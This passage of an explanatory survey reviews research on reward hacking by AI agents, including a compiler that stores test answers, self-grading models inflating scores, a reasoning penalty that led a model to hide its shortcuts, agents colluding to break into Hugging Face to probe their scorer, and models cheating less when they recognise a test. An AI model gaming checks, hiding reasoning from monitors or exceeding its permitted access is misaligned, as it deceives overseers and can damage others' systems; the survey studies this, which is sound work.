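| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
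| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex produced the lookup table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs in 2,900 lines of code. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored answer. Codex had written the genuine compiler earlier in the same run, but a search procedure called AIDE selected the table because it was choosing between versions by their visible scores.

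Deliberate exploits like this were rare. The database was a more typical failure: each of its routines worked alone but couldn't pass information to the others. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the visible tests gave the agent no credit for making the routines work together.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points because it was unfinished, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. A developer can learn from the gap how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but little about what the agent was trying to do.

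Larger projects had wider gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest had some.

More thorough visible tests sometimes narrowed the gap. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, however, the gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements for the same code.

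The fourth program in the table is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under a person's supervision. It passes every test in a suite of more than 900 programs that developers use to check compilers. But it also accepts invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite tests compilers only on valid programs, so accepting invalid ones doesn't lower a compiler's score. The 83.3% may even be too high, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development.

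An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, asked agents to speed up small routines used in training neural networks. In 73.8% of cases, the routine ran faster on its own but didn't speed up training. Some of these may have been real improvements too small to matter, since the study counted any speed-up that failed to carry over. The researchers also had the models review their own work for signs of gaming whenever the score improved. This lowered the rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on these routines but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

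### Language models in the gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles that researchers built in 2017 to separate the reward an agent observes from a hidden score for what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned them into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't state the goal. Some of the results were:

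| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Interruption | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

The tomato result is what we would expect if the model exploited the bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. In the supervisor puzzle, a shortcut through a dangerous area always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, rather than only when they could avoid the penalty, yet the gap between observed reward and hidden score was still large.

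In the boat race, an agent gets points for entering tiles marked with arrows, which are meant to lead it round a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. This resembles the boat's behavior in CoastRunners, but GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even by the written objective, since the Qwen model completed laps and earned more observed reward.

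A hidden score can also mislead. In the interruption puzzle, the score measures whether an agent lets itself be shut down, but the Qwen model scored well because it mistook the tile that triggers the shutdown for an object to collect and walked into it.

Some of these failures may come from missing instructions, since the models had to guess what they were supposed to do. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the missing goal explains a good deal of its failure, but the new score was still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached without being told the goal.

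The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Training raised that reward but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Encouraging them to explore didn't fix this.

### Models that grade themselves

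A test suite is at least separate from the program it checks. Developers also have language models evaluate their own answers, and if those evaluations become the reward, the model directly controls the measurement channel. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting (2025) work out when controlling that channel earns more reward than doing the task.

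Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on what it observes. Ordinary task actions can affect the observation only by changing the state of the world. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Some manipulating action always produces an expected reward of 1.
- No task action produces an expected reward above r_task, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

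An agent that manipulates at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it does one step of honest work first and then behaves as well as possible, its return is at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task.

For example, if honest work earns at most 0.8 per step and γ is 0.9, constant manipulation yields a return of 10, while taking one honest step first yields at most 9.8. The agent prefers to manipulate however patient it is.

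For a self-grading model, an action is a pair (y, g), where y is its answer and g is the grade it gives itself. If the reward is g, the best grade is always 1, whatever the answer. A good answer graded 1 therefore earns the same reward as nonsense graded 1. The proof shows that inflated grades earn more reward than honest ones, but it doesn't show that the model will stop doing the task.

The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds under each of these conditions:

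| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

The Honest condition separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive. Some of that may be due to the external score, which compares a summary's wording with a reference and can be low for a good summary that uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grades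 showed little or no inflation when they were not the reward.

Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, which is consistent with the indifference in the formal argument. Ignoring the self-assigned grade when calculating the reward removes the direct incentive to inflate it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it knew that people used them for something else, such as deciding whether to deploy it.

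### A penalty on the wrong text

A penalty can also refer to the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes another figure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

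If we treat that figure as a count of shortcuts, a run that began with 100 would have ended with 126. The number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned the penalty. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first one. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. Both runs were small, and neither was part of a model that Google released. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

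### Agents that investigated their scoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

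The test was meant to measure skill at a task, but the agents put much of their effort into the process that scored their work. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. Their motive is still an inference from their messages and written reasoning. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

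More recent models cheat less in at least some tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage met the measurable part of the request by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

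A test for cheating is also a measurement, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the result comes from one environment, but it is a reason to doubt that low rates in tests reflect how a model behaves elsewhere.

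A model's beliefs about its grader can also matter, as they did for o3. *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earned points. Its gaming wouldn't depend on these beliefs if it were just a habit of taking shortcuts.

### True reward and proxy reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent optimises a measure that only approximates what its designers want. The true reward r\* gives each outcome o a value between −1 and 1, according to the designers' preferences. The agent receives a proxy reward r̂ instead. It knows the true environment, so for any policy π it knows the probability ρ(o | π) of each outcome. It then chooses the policy with the highest

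Σ ρ(o | π) r̂(o),

while the designers judge that policy by

Σ ρ(o | π) r\*(o).

The two C compilers from the same Codex run fit this model if r̂ is the visible pass rate and r\* is the held-out pass rate. The genuine compiler has r̂ = 0.53 and r\* = 0.43, and the lookup table has r̂ = 0.97 and r\* = 0. An agent that never thought of the table would submit the compiler, while a more resourceful one would submit the table, so greater ability makes the result worse under the same proxy.

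Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set somewhere between the results of two robots, neither of which knows anything about its designers' wishes. One is controlled by an untrained neural network and also knows nothing about the world, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward function. Its result is probably terrible, because it can rearrange the world to increase its reward.

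Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective defined on outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe. Avoiding this through a better objective would take an impractical amount of information about r\*. This information is measured as the mutual information between r\* and r̂, which can't exceed the number of bits in the designers' message to the agent. For example, a thousand yes-or-no judgements about which of two outcomes is better convey at most 1,000 bits. The corrupted-reward theorem also rules out guarantees for an agent that lacks enough information, but in that case the agent lacks information about how far to trust the signal.

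The proven remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the agent avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, as the agent that submitted the genuine compiler did. The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating people.

SpecBench seems to show the opposite, since stronger models had smaller gaps. But those models were far from finding the best possible policy for the visible tests, and they used some of their extra ability to build better software. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises the proxy, which a trained model may not do. For example, the agent in CoinRun was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to head for the end of the level.

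In the paper's example of a coding agent, an outcome is a sequence of future observations, such as requests, data and logs, so r\* and r̂ both score the same records. If the agent ran an electricity grid, a blackout that left no trace in those records wouldn't lower even the true reward. This definition lets the model represent the boat's problem, where a rule scores the wrong thing, but not the gripper's, unless the records eventually show that the hand was empty.
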